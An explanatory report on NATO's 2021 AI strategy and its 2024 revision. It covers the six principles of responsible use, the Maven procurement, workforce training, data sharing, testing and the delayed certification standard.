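# NATO's revised 2024 Artificial Intelligence Strategy and what it changed

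## The 2021 strategy and why NATO revised it

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has had a common strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2021. It released a revised version on 10 July 2024, at its Washington summit. According to the release notice, the purpose was to accelerate the use of AI within the Alliance "in a safe and responsible way" (NATO, 2024). The revision kept the six ethical principles of the first strategy and the core of its four aims. It also covered testing and staff skills in more detail and identified AI-enabled disinformation as a threat.

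### What a NATO strategy is

A NATO strategy is a political agreement rather than a law. It guides the Alliance's own bodies and its members' armed forces. The member states, which NATO calls Allies, consult rather than vote, until they have a version all of them can accept. This is why NATO describes its decisions as the collective will of its member states. The Allies own most of NATO's forces and decide for themselves what to buy and how to use it.

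Herzog and Kunertova (2024), drawing on interviews with senior officials in Brussels, conclude in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* that the success of NATO's AI policy depends entirely on national authorities. NATO has neither the capacity nor the mandate to monitor whether Allies adopt a technology or to enforce its standards. In their view, publishing principles without that power is risky because NATO loses credibility if some members ignore them. NATO has more control over how the strategy is applied within the NATO Enterprise, its term for its own headquarters, commands and agencies.

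Both strategies are public only as summaries. In November 2023 David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, promised to make the revised text "as public as we can", according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). NATO then published a summary of twenty short paragraphs. Neither summary contains a budget or a deadline, and outsiders cannot tell whether the full texts do.

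The summaries also limit comparison between the two strategies. Each strategy has a list of Outcomes, the results NATO wants to reach. The revised summary lists nine and mentions that the 2021 strategy had six, but the 2021 summary does not list them. A reader can therefore compare the wording of the aims but not of the Outcomes. A phrase that appears only in the 2024 summary is also not necessarily new, since it may have appeared in the unpublished part of the 2021 text.

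### The strategy of 2021

NATO was late to address emerging technologies but then moved fairly quickly. Herzog and Kunertova found only one passing reference to them in its 2010 strategic concept, the document that sets the Alliance's general direction. According to the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, leaders agreed a roadmap for seven technology areas, including AI, in December 2019. Defence ministers endorsed an overall strategy for these areas in February 2021. Work on a separate AI strategy began at about the same time, and the ministers agreed to it on 21 October 2021, along with NATO's first policy on the use of data. NATO (2021) announced that strategies for the other priority technologies would follow the same ethical approach.

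The summary that NATO published sets out four aims:

1. to lead by example and encourage the responsible development and use of AI for defence and security;
2. to accelerate the adoption of AI and make it a normal part of military capabilities, while improving interoperability, the ability of different Allies' forces and systems to work together;
3. to protect and monitor Allied AI technologies and the Allies' ability to innovate;
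4. to identify and safeguard against malicious use of AI by states and other actors.

Faster adoption was an aim from the start, but the 2021 summary is mostly about responsible use, especially the six Principles of Responsible Use. Allies and NATO committed to applying these principles to the AI applications they develop and consider for deployment, at the various stages of each application's life. NATO gives no examples, so the examples here are hypothetical.

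- Lawfulness: Allies will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, as applicable. A staff that uses software to propose targets would still have to apply the rule against attacking civilians.
- Responsibility and accountability: people will apply appropriate judgment and care, and a human being will be clearly responsible. A commander who approves a strike on an AI system's recommendation answers for that strike.
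- Explainability and traceability: AI applications will be appropriately understandable and transparent, with methods and sources that others can review. An analyst who receives an alert about a troop build-up could look up which satellite images led to it.
- Reliability: each application will have an explicit, well-defined use, and Allies will test its safety, security and robustness within that use throughout its life. If developers tested a vehicle-recognition model on desert images, a unit in the Arctic would need new tests before relying on it.
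- Governability: operators will be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves. The crew of a warship could shut down an automated defence system that began to track an airliner.
- Bias mitigation: Allies will take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data. Soldiers who check identities with face recognition would need to know whether it misidentifies women, or members of one ethnic group, more often than others.

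NATO drew these principles from commitments that it and its members already had. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes NATO's approach as relatively similar to the principles of the US Department of Defense. The Alliance called its list a baseline, noted that some Allies already had national principles, and said that nothing in it supersedes existing obligations.

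The wording gives governments wide discretion. Judgment, transparency and human-machine interaction must all be "appropriate", but the summary does not define the term. None of the six principles bans a type of weapon or requires a person to approve each use of force. This flexibility probably made it easier for the 30 governments then in the Alliance to agree, but it also means that two Allies could run quite different systems and both claim to comply.

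Just after the ministers' meeting, van Weel said that the principles only mean something if NATO can apply them to how people develop and use the technology (C4ISRNET, *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence*, 2021). Two new bodies were to help NATO do this.

The first is the Data and AI Review Board. On 13 October 2022, defence ministers agreed to set it up, and it first met in February 2023. Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. The board turns the principles into practical tools, including a certification standard. Under NATO's founding document for the board, leaders of AI projects inside the NATO Enterprise must periodically assess how well they adhere to the principles, while Allies may choose whether to use the board's tools. NATO also warned in the document against raising "unnecessary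 barriers" to the adoption of AI, so its work on responsible use already reflected a concern about speed well before the revision.

The second is the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), an agency that runs competitions for start-ups, offers them grants and mentoring, and has a network of test centres. NATO leaders agreed to launch it in June 2021. In November 2023, DIANA announced its first group of 44 companies, chosen from more than 1,300 applicants. It is small for its task. Herzog and Kunertova put its budget at €50 million, compared with more than $4 billion a year for DARPA, the US military research agency NATO officials compare it to.

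### Why NATO revised it

The 2021 strategy predates the spread of generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images or audio on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after the ministers' meeting. In November 2023, van Weel told reporters that the strategy would be reviewed in 2024 and that the new version would include language on generative AI. The review therefore seems to have been due anyway, and much of its content seems to have come from the new technology. C4ISRNET reported worries at the time that sensitive intelligence might leak through systems that need large amounts of data, and that hostile actors might turn confidential documents into deepfakes, which are convincing but false recordings or images.

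NATO seems to have had reasons beyond generative AI for wanting to move faster. In a presentation on 23 May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Mimi Nguyen, a NATO adviser on data and AI, announced a revision "with a focus on accelerating responsible adoption", due at the Washington summit seven weeks later (Nguyen, 2024). The main challenges listed on the slides include technology that was developing faster than rules and standards, and faster than organisations could adopt it. The slides also list scarce and poor data, hostile uses of AI, and systems that decision-makers do not trust because they cannot see how the systems work. On this view, the 2021 strategy had fallen behind because the technology had changed and NATO was slow to adopt even the tools already available.

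The revised strategy also won approval at a higher level. Defence ministers had endorsed the first strategy, while heads of state and government endorsed the second in July 2024. Finland and Sweden had joined NATO in the meantime, so this was the first version to have the agreement of all 32 Allies. In their summit declaration (NATO, 2024), the leaders promised to implement the revised strategy and to promote the principles of responsible use. The importance of this higher approval is easy to overstate, because the promise shares one sentence of a very long declaration with the leaders' new strategies for quantum technology and biotechnology, and it gave NATO no new means of enforcement.

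The revision did not replace the first strategy. On 30 November 2026, NATO still listed both as current strategies and presented them together as the source of its aims for AI. Keeping both is useful because the revised summary only names the six principles, so readers need the 2021 text to find out what Allies promised under "governability", for example.

Political support for the strategy is less settled than its formal status. In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief published on 24 November by the International Centre for Defence and Security, a Tallinn think tank, Helena Eglit, Tomas Jermalavičius and Grete Põder argue that the second Trump administration has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. They cite a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of the most advanced models, and a new Pentagon strategy with similar goals. NATO's own revision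 had also called for speed, so the disagreement is about the word "responsible" in "responsible adoption". It affects procurement because European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with the shared principles. The three also argue for a European AI industry, which gives them a reason to stress the gap.

### How the revised strategy describes AI

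Neither strategy's public summary defines AI. NATO's terminology database has older definitions, which *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) traces to 1995 and 2005. The 1995 definition describes AI as the capability of a machine or program to perform tasks that people generally associate with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. This covers both chess programs and chatbots, so it is little help to officials deciding what to test or buy.

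The summary of the revised strategy that NATO published in 2024 draws a more useful distinction between narrow AI and frontier or foundation models. Narrow AI performs a specific task, such as finding ships in satellite images. Frontier or foundation models are multi-purpose, so the same model may summarise an intelligence report and write software. NATO concluded that AI was becoming a general-purpose technology, that narrow AI and frontier models involved different risks and different actors, and that it was vital to use the new tools, where applicable, "as soon as possible".

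The 2021 principle of reliability is harder to apply to a general model than to the ship-finder. It requires a system to have an explicit, well-defined use, within which Allies can test it. A general model has no single use, so either someone has to define and test each military task separately or the commitment becomes very loose. According to the 2021 summary, the principles apply to all types of AI, and the revised summary leaves them unchanged.

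NATO also named several related issues that merited its attention, including a possible shortage of good public data for training AI models. Developers of general models have relied heavily on text and images from the open internet. If that supply shrinks, data that belong to governments and armed forces become more valuable, but Allies would have to be willing to share them, and the data would have to be fit for use. Nguyen's slides include calls for better quality controls and more sharing between Allies, which suggests that NATO had trouble with both.

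Energy is also a concern, because training and running large models takes a great deal of computing power. The summary mentions the implications for energy consumption but does not elaborate. For a military alliance, part of the concern is vulnerability to attack. Kunertova, whose study the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, warns that an adversary could attack an AI system by damaging the data centres, cables or satellites it depends on. She lists a resilient power supply among the conditions for keeping the risks manageable.

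The last of these issues concerns armed forces adopting products that companies designed for civilians. During the Cold War, much technology passed from military laboratories to commercial firms. Herzog and Kunertova describe how this has since reversed, with armed forces importing what technology companies and start-ups make for other customers. An office assistant built on a general model may work well for a logistics staff, but its maker may not have tested it on classified networks, against an enemy who feeds it false data, or with military terms and maps. There are also governance questions, such as who may see the data that soldiers enter and who is accountable when a person and a machine make a bad decision together. NATO listed these as problems to overcome, but the public summary does not explain how.

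## Faster adoption and an AI-ready workforce

An armed force has adopted an AI system only when its staff use it for routine work and have changed their procedures to fit. Developing or buying the system is not enough, because staff may go on working as they did before.

Adoption can come long after purchase. In March 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System NATO, AI-enabled command software made by the US company Palantir. A year later the alliance was still installing it in its operational headquarters. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding" what Maven could do.

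### What changed in the aims and Outcomes

The differences between the two sets of aims are small.

| Aim | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible use | Lead by example and encourage responsible development and use | The same | None |
| Adoption | Speed up adoption and improve interoperability, including through proposals for use cases, new structures and new programmes | Speed up adoption, with interoperability as "a key element", including through the delivery of use cases | "Proposals for" use cases became "delivery of" them; new structures and programmes dropped out |
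| Protection | Protect and monitor AI technologies and the ability to innovate | The same, and manage related risks | Risk management added |
| Threats | Safeguard against malicious use by state and non-state actors | Safeguard against adversarial use | New term for hostile use |

A use case is a specific job for AI, such as sorting satellite images. In 2021 NATO committed to proposing use cases, and in 2024 it committed to delivering working systems for them. The 2024 strategy no longer calls for new structures, probably because NATO had set up the main ones by then, including the Data and AI Review Board and DIANA.

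The nine Outcomes are more specific than the aims. NATO added some of them in 2024 but did not identify which. In short, they are:

1. more AI use cases for NATO's own bodies, and a faster route from use case to military capability;
2. measurable steps by Allies to build AI into their forces, through NATO's defence planning;
3. a more capable, AI-ready workforce across the Alliance;
4. more standards, assessment templates and other tools for responsible adoption;
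5. a deeper understanding of AI, including how adversaries may use it;
6. the main elements of an Alliance-wide system for testing AI;
7. growing interoperability between all AI systems in the Alliance;
8. a larger part in shaping international norms for military AI;
9. measures to deal with the convergence of AI and other emerging technologies.

### What "measurable steps" could mean

The second Outcome matters most for national forces, because Allies develop almost all their military capabilities themselves. Through the NATO Defence Planning Process, the Alliance works out what forces it needs, divides the total into Capability Targets for each Ally, and reviews their progress.

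An AI commitment could become part of such a target. As a hypothetical example, NATO might ask an Ally for a reconnaissance unit that can sort drone video automatically by 2029. Reviewers could check whether the unit had the software and good enough data, and whether analysts used the results. Counting only software licences would measure purchases rather than adoption. An Ally that missed the target would face awkward questions from the others but no penalty.

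Defence ministers agreed new targets in June 2025, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. Each country's targets are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many mention AI.

Six days after NATO released the revised strategy, the Center for AI Policy's *NATO Updates AI Strategy and Includes Emphasis on AI Safety* (2024) described this and similar frameworks as "more aspirational than concrete". The criticism was mild, and the US advocacy group otherwise welcomed the text. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) similarly noted that NATO wanted its members to use generative AI as soon as possible but did not explain how.

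The criticism fits the public summary, which lacks deadlines and budgets and makes no named body or official answerable for an Outcome. It mentions DIANA as a contributor but does not mention the Data and AI Review Board. Six of the nine Outcomes call for something to grow, increase or deepen, with no starting point or threshold, so NATO could claim "growing interoperability" after connecting one more pair of systems. The main exception is the reference to measurable steps, but the measurements are secret.

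### The workforce

In the 2021 summary, NATO mentioned staff only briefly, as "NATO technical and policy-based AI talent", which suggests a group of specialists. By 2024 it wanted an AI-ready workforce "across the Alliance" and expected AI to affect both soldiers and civilians. It said this might require, for example, retraining, high-level expertise, changes in job roles, and technical experts who work more closely with military operations.

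These changes would affect people who do not think of themselves as AI staff. An intelligence analyst who used to search images for vehicles might instead check the vehicles that a model has found, and would need to know when the model tends to fail. A programmer might move from an IT department to a planning team. NATO's interest in skills predates the 2024 strategy. Its outside advisers were working on a Human Capital Innovation Policy in 2022, with recommendations on how to attract, keep and develop technical employees, according to the timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026).

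Much of the training that NATO has publicised since the revision concerns Maven. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), the alliance's exercise centre in Stavanger, Norway, reported that more than 100 people attended a Maven course there in August 2025, with one version for general users and another for developers. In January 2026 the centre demonstrated Maven tools that its staff had built, and it took over responsibility for introducing AI into NATO training (Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). Part of this work is to automate the scripts of events and incidents that drive a military exercise, which the centre expects to save a good deal of staff time. For exercise planners, this is the kind of change in job roles that the revised strategy anticipated.

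Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who heads NATO's Task Force Maven, also wants soldiers to write their own applications. In June 2026 he predicted that online training would produce "hundreds of builders" by the end of the year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

By November, David saw habit as a problem. He said in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026) that admirals and generals supported the new tools, but many officers of his own rank preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint". He called these officers the frozen middle and their thinking dangerous. His account is believable for a large organisation, but he is responsible for the rollout, and some of the reluctance may be sensible, since an officer who has seen a language model invent a fact has good reason to keep checking by hand.

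NATO's accounts of the training report attendance and enthusiasm, but not whether trainees could recognise a wrong answer from the system afterwards. That is arguably the most important skill for responsible use.

### The case for speed

NATO's case for faster adoption begins with two claims that leaders agreed on in its *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025): companies were developing products faster than Allies could buy and integrate them, and rivals were narrowing the Alliance's technological edge. The first is hard to dispute, but the public plan gives no evidence for the second. A fast-moving market is also a reason to avoid large commitments, because software that NATO buys in a hurry may soon be outdated and hard to replace once its data and procedures depend on it. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, has asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly" or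 look for other solutions.

Delay in adopting AI erodes military advantage. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, Task Force Maven's chief of AI, argues that some of the world's most experienced soldiers now serve in countries hostile to NATO. He said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that the Alliance could make up for this if the people who need data from all 32 members got it in time.

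Faster decisions may also be worse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI decision support can weaken the human judgment on which compliance with the law of armed conflict depends. One reason is automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Another is that the law requires qualitative judgments that a statistical estimate cannot replace, such as whether expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of such tools is lawful.

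These objections are strongest for targeting. A headquarters that takes two days to find out which of its units are short of fuel would benefit from better software, with little legal risk. The case for fast adoption is therefore much stronger for some uses than for others, but NATO's public texts hardly make this distinction beyond the words "where applicable".

NATO responds to such worries by arguing that responsible use helps adoption. The founding document for its Data and AI Review Board lists among its aims building trust with operators and the public, and NATO expected responsible practices to produce more reliable systems and so an advantage over rivals. Distrust does slow adoption, as Nguyen's slides acknowledged. But a serious review takes time, and reviewers will sometimes conclude that a system is not ready. The board's instruction to avoid "unnecessary barriers" does not specify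 who decides which barriers are necessary.

### Maven as a test

Maven began as a US military system. It draws data from many classified and public sources into one searchable database, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* explains. A staff officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies, social-media reports of unrest or targeting data on an adversary. The NATO version includes large language models. Its purposes include targeting, planning and faster decisions, according to NATO's communications agency, the NCIA.

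NATO acquired Palantir's Maven system six months after outlining the requirement, one of the fastest procurements in its history, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). One reason for the speed is that Allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, according to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025). A representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, defended the choice by saying that nine Allies were already using Maven in real operations. NATO did not disclose the price.

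NATO did much of its own testing after the purchase. Officials planned to demonstrate Maven at the Alliance's 2025 interoperability exercise but not to test it officially there, for technical reasons. David described a later exercise that year as the first real test for NATO's operational command. The software reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The whole process took about 21 months, of which the purchase took six.

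David told SIGNAL Media that Maven had more than 10,000 users by mid-2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a post by David saying that staff built more than 50 applications in Maven during 2025. These numbers suggest real use, although a user count doesn't show how often people log in or whether they make better decisions. Eight people ran Maven, with plans to double the team.

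Moving quickly also left NATO with a single US supplier for the platform, though Maven can run AI models from other companies, including France's Mistral. This dependence drew more concern in October 2026, when Ukraine reported new restrictions on its use of a satellite service from the US company SpaceX. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Europe, responded that neither the company nor the US government could switch Maven off (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*). David similarly argues that NATO owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls software updates. Both men have an interest in reassuring customers, but these arrangements do address the fear of a sudden shutdown. They do less to address the longer-term problem of who would maintain and improve the software if NATO and Palantir fell out.

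Allies have drawn different conclusions for their own forces:

- Germany and France have not adopted Maven, citing reliance on a US company. France tested an alternative called Arcadia at a NATO exercise in June 2026.
- The Netherlands wants a European system but will use Palantir until one is ready. Under the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support System’* (2026), only security-screened Dutch nationals may work on it, the data stay under Dutch control, and access is limited to metadata. A motion by a member of parliament, Dassen (2026), in *Motie van het lid Dassen*, called for an end to all use of Palantir within two years.
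- Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

Much less is public about whether Maven complies with the six Principles of Responsible Use. NATO requires its AI project leaders to complete a self-assessment, so one should exist for Maven, but NATO does not appear to have published it. Neither the NCIA's announcement of the purchase nor SHAPE's announcement of full capability mentions the principles. SHAPE did report a full security accreditation, which allows Maven to run on NATO's classified network. That accreditation covers the protection of information and does not establish whether the system's suggestions are reliable or its users remain accountable.

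Lubecke said in the interview that if a country shares an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, Maven can automatically keep it out of targeting work. This is better than relying on an officer to remember the restriction. But Lubecke also described a future in which machines pass data directly to each other and "the human can only get involved when they have to", though people would keep some ability to change the course of a fight. It is hard to judge from outside how that would fit the commitment to clear human responsibility.

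### The 24-month limit

On 25 June 2025, three months after NATO bought Maven, its leaders endorsed the Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague. The plan aims to take no more than 24 months, in general, from identifying a need to integrating a new technology product into Allied forces. Within that period, market research should take about three months, and testing and integration should take about twelve months after an Ally has identified possible solutions. If the steps follow one another, about nine months remain for contracts and everything else.

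The limit is flexible, because each of these periods applies only "in general" and a footnote allows the 24 months to vary with the product and the maturity of the technology. Allies are responsible for carrying out the plan, and much of the cooperation in it is voluntary. They also accepted more "acquisition and procedural risks", though adoption must still follow the Principles of Responsible Use. To help officials work this way, NATO promised one training course for procurement experts and another for decision-makers and defence planners.

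A NATO official quoted in UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* called the 24-month limit realistic and said forces could acquire ready-made commercial products in six to nine months. Maven fits both figures, since NATO bought it in six months and had it fully working within 24. But it was an easy case because the US military had already developed and used it. The official was more guarded about AI in general, saying integration was "case by case".

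The plan sets the kind of deadline that the public AI strategy lacks, but it does not seem to have come from the strategy. It covers all new technology, and NATO's timeline traces it to a different July 2024 document, an annual report on emerging technologies. The strategy and the plan seem to be separate responses to the same worry about slow procurement.

The link between the strategy and Maven is also uncertain. NATO outlined its requirement six months before the contract, so around September 2024, about two months after leaders endorsed the revised strategy. The purchase fits a policy of delivering use cases. But the NCIA's announcement does not mention the strategy, and NATO could have been interested in Maven because US commanders use it widely. The strategy would affect adoption most directly through any AI commitments in the 2025 Capability Targets, which remain classified.

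## Interoperability, standards and testing

Maven gives NATO's operational headquarters a common piece of AI software. In the revised strategy, NATO set the much broader goal of increasing interoperability "between all AI systems throughout the Alliance". Taken literally, this is an enormous task. The US Department of Defense alone reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. If each were a single system, linking every one to every other would take more than 71,000 connections. Most would be pointless, since there is no reason to exchange data between, for example, a payroll assistant and a mine-hunting sonar.

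A more sensible reading is that AI systems should work together where their results are used to make the same decision. Even then, Allies could share four quite different things.

| In common | Hypothetical example | The 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Norway lets Danish developers train a model on its sonar recordings | Calls for good data, with no promise to share it |
| Software | A Polish command system can read alerts from an Italian drone | An Outcome, but no method |
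| Test evidence | Finland accepts part of Spain's test results for an image classifier | A planned Alliance-wide testing landscape |
| Rules on authority | Two Allies agree who may approve a strike when they share targeting software | Accountability between people and machines listed as an issue, with no rule |

In 2021 NATO expected its six principles to bring about much of the interoperability between Allies by giving them a coherent approach. Shared principles may help governments trust each other's systems, but they do not ensure that one country's software can read another's data.

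### Data that Allies can use together

NATO's revised strategy treats "AI-ready, quality data" as a prerequisite for reliable AI. However, even if each Ally's data is good by its own standards, the data can still be confusing when combined.

Two Allies that each train a model on their own images, with their own labels and priorities, could send contradictory reports to the same NATO commander. Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, gave this example at a conference in May 2026 and asked which report the commander should use, and with what confidence, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (2026).

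Two countries' models could count different numbers of tanks in the same photograph without either malfunctioning. Suppose one country labels every tracked vehicle as a tank, while the other separates tanks from engineering vehicles. One model might report forty tanks and the other twenty-five. Confidence scores would not settle the matter. A score of 80 per cent is only useful if the developers have checked that such answers are right about 80 per cent of the time.

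Lynch wanted common metadata (records of where data came from and how it was processed), common documentation for models, and common interfaces, so that each new source does not need its own custom connection. Defense News' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reported the same speech as a call for "one common AI model". In the words Breaking Defense quotes, Lynch asks only for common documentation, which is far more realistic because 32 countries could keep their own models and describe them in the same way. NATO has experience with this kind of work through its hundreds of standardisation agreements, on matters such as air defence and data formats.

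The Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem is NATO's attempt to get Allies to share more data. In slides from May 2024, Nguyen described it as a pilot for public and unclassified information, meant to remove barriers between separate data collections and produce more labelled data for training models. A possible maritime version would combine ship-tracking signals, satellite images, radar, sonar and ocean data. NATO still had to find countries willing to lead it or contribute to it.

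Starting with unclassified data is reasonable because the legal obstacles are smaller. But training a model to detect submarines by sound requires recordings of them, which navies keep secret. Progress also seems to have been slow. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued before the June 2025 summit in The Hague that NATO still had to get the ecosystem started, although 22 members had committed to buying cloud services together. Many European members also lack secure cloud infrastructure and enough computing power for AI, according to *Securing the Digital Backbone* (2025), by the Dutch think tank HCSS.

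Several NATO officials regard rules and habits as a bigger obstacle than technology. Tom Goffus, the assistant secretary general for operations, said in November 2025 that NATO had enough sensors to track many air threats but that their data was held in incompatible systems, which he said was "not a technical problem" (Inside Defense, *NATO official*, 2025). A year later Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, reportedly said that outdated security policies were holding back NATO's use of AI by limiting the classified information that Allies can share.

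Vandier's remarks come from *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which cited Rapporteur, a newsletter from the news site Euractiv. The exact wording deserves some caution because Russia has an interest in making NATO look hampered. The substance is believable, though, because Sputnik's summary of Lynch's speech in the same article broadly fits the US reports of it. Lynch also asked for new classification guides and new rules on releasing information, and in February 2025 Vandier had told Euronews (2025) that the 32 members needed to work together with confidence in their data.

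Classification rules written for documents are hard to apply to AI. If a developer trains a model on one Ally's secret images, anyone who uses the model may learn something about them. Classifying the model as strictly as the images would keep it from most of the Alliance, but classifying it more loosely would expose that Ally's sources to a leak in any of the 31 other countries. This risk justifies some of the caution that Vandier complained about.

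Commercial data are easier to share. On 17 November 2026, NATO and the US Space Force launched a Global Data Marketplace to speed up the purchase of commercial space data (NATO, 2026). In May, Lynch had said that commercial data mostly reached NATO through "exceptions and workarounds". The marketplace should give buyers a regular way to obtain such data. Allies will still have to agree who may see the results when an AI system combines purchased images with secret ones.

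### Testing a system somewhere new

Allies can share test results more easily than secret data, but they need to know what each result covers. These checks are usually called TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), though organisations define and order the four terms slightly differently.

Take a hypothetical classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Spain uses it to find military vehicles in drone pictures of dry, open country, and Finland wants to use it over snowy forest. The Finnish checks might go like this:

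1. Define the use. The army decides which vehicles the classifier must find, from what height and in what weather, and how many mistakes its analysts can tolerate.
2. Verification. Engineers check that the software meets its specification. It has to run on the available computers, accept Finnish image formats and record which picture led to each alert.
3. Testing. They run it on 1,000 new Finnish pictures, of which 100 contain a vehicle. In the same test in Spain, it found 95 of the 100 and raised 10 false alarms. In Finland it finds 70 and raises 60.
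4. Evaluation. Analysts work out what these figures mean for the mission. About nine in ten alerts were correct in Spain, but only a little over half are in Finland. A real patrol would probably do worse, because vehicles are rarer than in the test. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 contained one, the same error rates would produce about 7 correct alerts and 66 false ones.
5. Validation. Soldiers use the classifier in a winter exercise, with camouflage and decoys, to find out whether it helps them do the job better than they could without it.

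The developers could retrain the classifier on Finnish pictures, but Finland would then have to repeat much of this work. It could still reuse Spain's test method, documentation and some of the verification. Spain's accuracy figures would be no use, and could be dangerous if a buyer took them as a general guarantee. Shared test evidence therefore depends on detailed records of each test's conditions as well as good laboratories.

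In 2021 NATO said only that national AI test centres "could support" its ambitions through DIANA, which was still in preparation, and that NATO test centres would develop best practices. By 2024 it wanted the main elements of an Alliance-wide testing landscape that would use DIANA's centres. It also asked more of Allied test facilities, which should be able to determine, under a variety of technical and operational conditions, whether an application is safe to use and complies with the six principles.

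The commitment on testing is one of the clearer changes between the summaries of the original and revised strategies, although part of it was to better understand which services, skilled testers, AI safety bodies and certification bodies were already available. NATO said it would then recommend a baseline of good practice.

In March 2024, four months before the revision, DIANA expanded its network from 90 test centres to 182, in 28 countries, according to NATO. DIANA supports start-ups in many fields, so the total does not show how many of the centres can test AI or check it against the strategy's principles.

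The first testing campaign that NATO has publicly labelled TEVV took place on a separate network, the NATO Innovation Ranges, where forces and companies can try out new technology. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed to set up the ranges in June 2025. The Latvian range, which specialises in uncrewed systems, started the campaign in March 2026. NATO's timeline mentions it in one line, without listing the systems or any results.

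Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, described counter-drone trials in Latvia and quoted an officer who thought drones were "a couple of steps ahead" of the defences against them. In October the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Ādažos un Sēlijā norisinās līdz šim vērienīgākais NATO jauno tehnoloģiju eksperiments* (2026) announced NATO's most ambitious trials of new technology so far, at two Latvian bases. The trials covered communications, counter-drone sensors and weapons, and targeting for long-range strikes.

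Trials like these measure performance, which is only part of what the principles require. A record of hits and misses helps to establish reliability, but it does not show whether an operator can find out why the software chose a target or stop it in time.

Counter-drone equipment may be the first area in which Allies share test evidence. At their July 2026 summit in Ankara, they announced a marketplace for counter-drone systems that NATO has tested and that are compatible with its other equipment. This testing will save time and money only if national buyers accept the results instead of repeating the tests themselves.

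### The certification standard

The Data and AI Review Board was supposed to provide a way to measure responsible use. At its first meeting, on 7 February 2023, it began work on a certification standard that would turn the six principles into concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability. The standard was due by the end of that year (NATO, 2023).

Nearly three years after that deadline, NATO does not appear to have published the standard. NATO's timeline, updated on 9 November 2026, lists the start of the work but not its completion. A version may exist for internal use, but companies were also among the intended users, and they can't design products to meet a standard they haven't seen.

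The standard would have had limits in any case. In the board's founding document, NATO described it as a process standard, meaning it would assess how a team develops and manages a system. An assessor might ask whether the team documented its data, named a responsible person and tested for bias. The Spanish classifier could pass all these checks and still miss vehicles in the snow. Even NATO's own bodies would have to comply only once the standard was "issued".

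In the revised strategy, NATO made a looser promise of "a growing range" of standards, assessment templates, review processes and other tools. There is a reasonable case for this, because one certificate suits a classifier with a single job better than a general model that its developer updates every few months, and a project team may learn more from a good template than from a pass mark. But the revision also dropped the deadline, which would have let anyone check in January 2024 whether the standard was out.

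The UN resolution that NATO appears to cite as a guide to responsible AI sets no standard for targeting or weapons. NATO wrote in 2024 that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI", but did not name the resolution. The description fits the one that the Assembly adopted in March 2024 on a US proposal, which explicitly covers only AI outside the military domain. It could still guide NATO's use of translation or personnel software. The Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI in December 2024, five months after NATO revised its strategy.

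### How far US and European policy have diverged

Without a published standard, Allies depend more heavily on a shared understanding of the principles. US policy has put that understanding in doubt.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and sets new development timelines. In the Pentagon's 2022 plan, responsible AI meant applying ethical principles so that soldiers could trust their systems and adopt them faster. According to GAO, the 2026 strategy clarifies that responsible AI is also to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Such policies can include a supplier's own rules against certain uses of its model.

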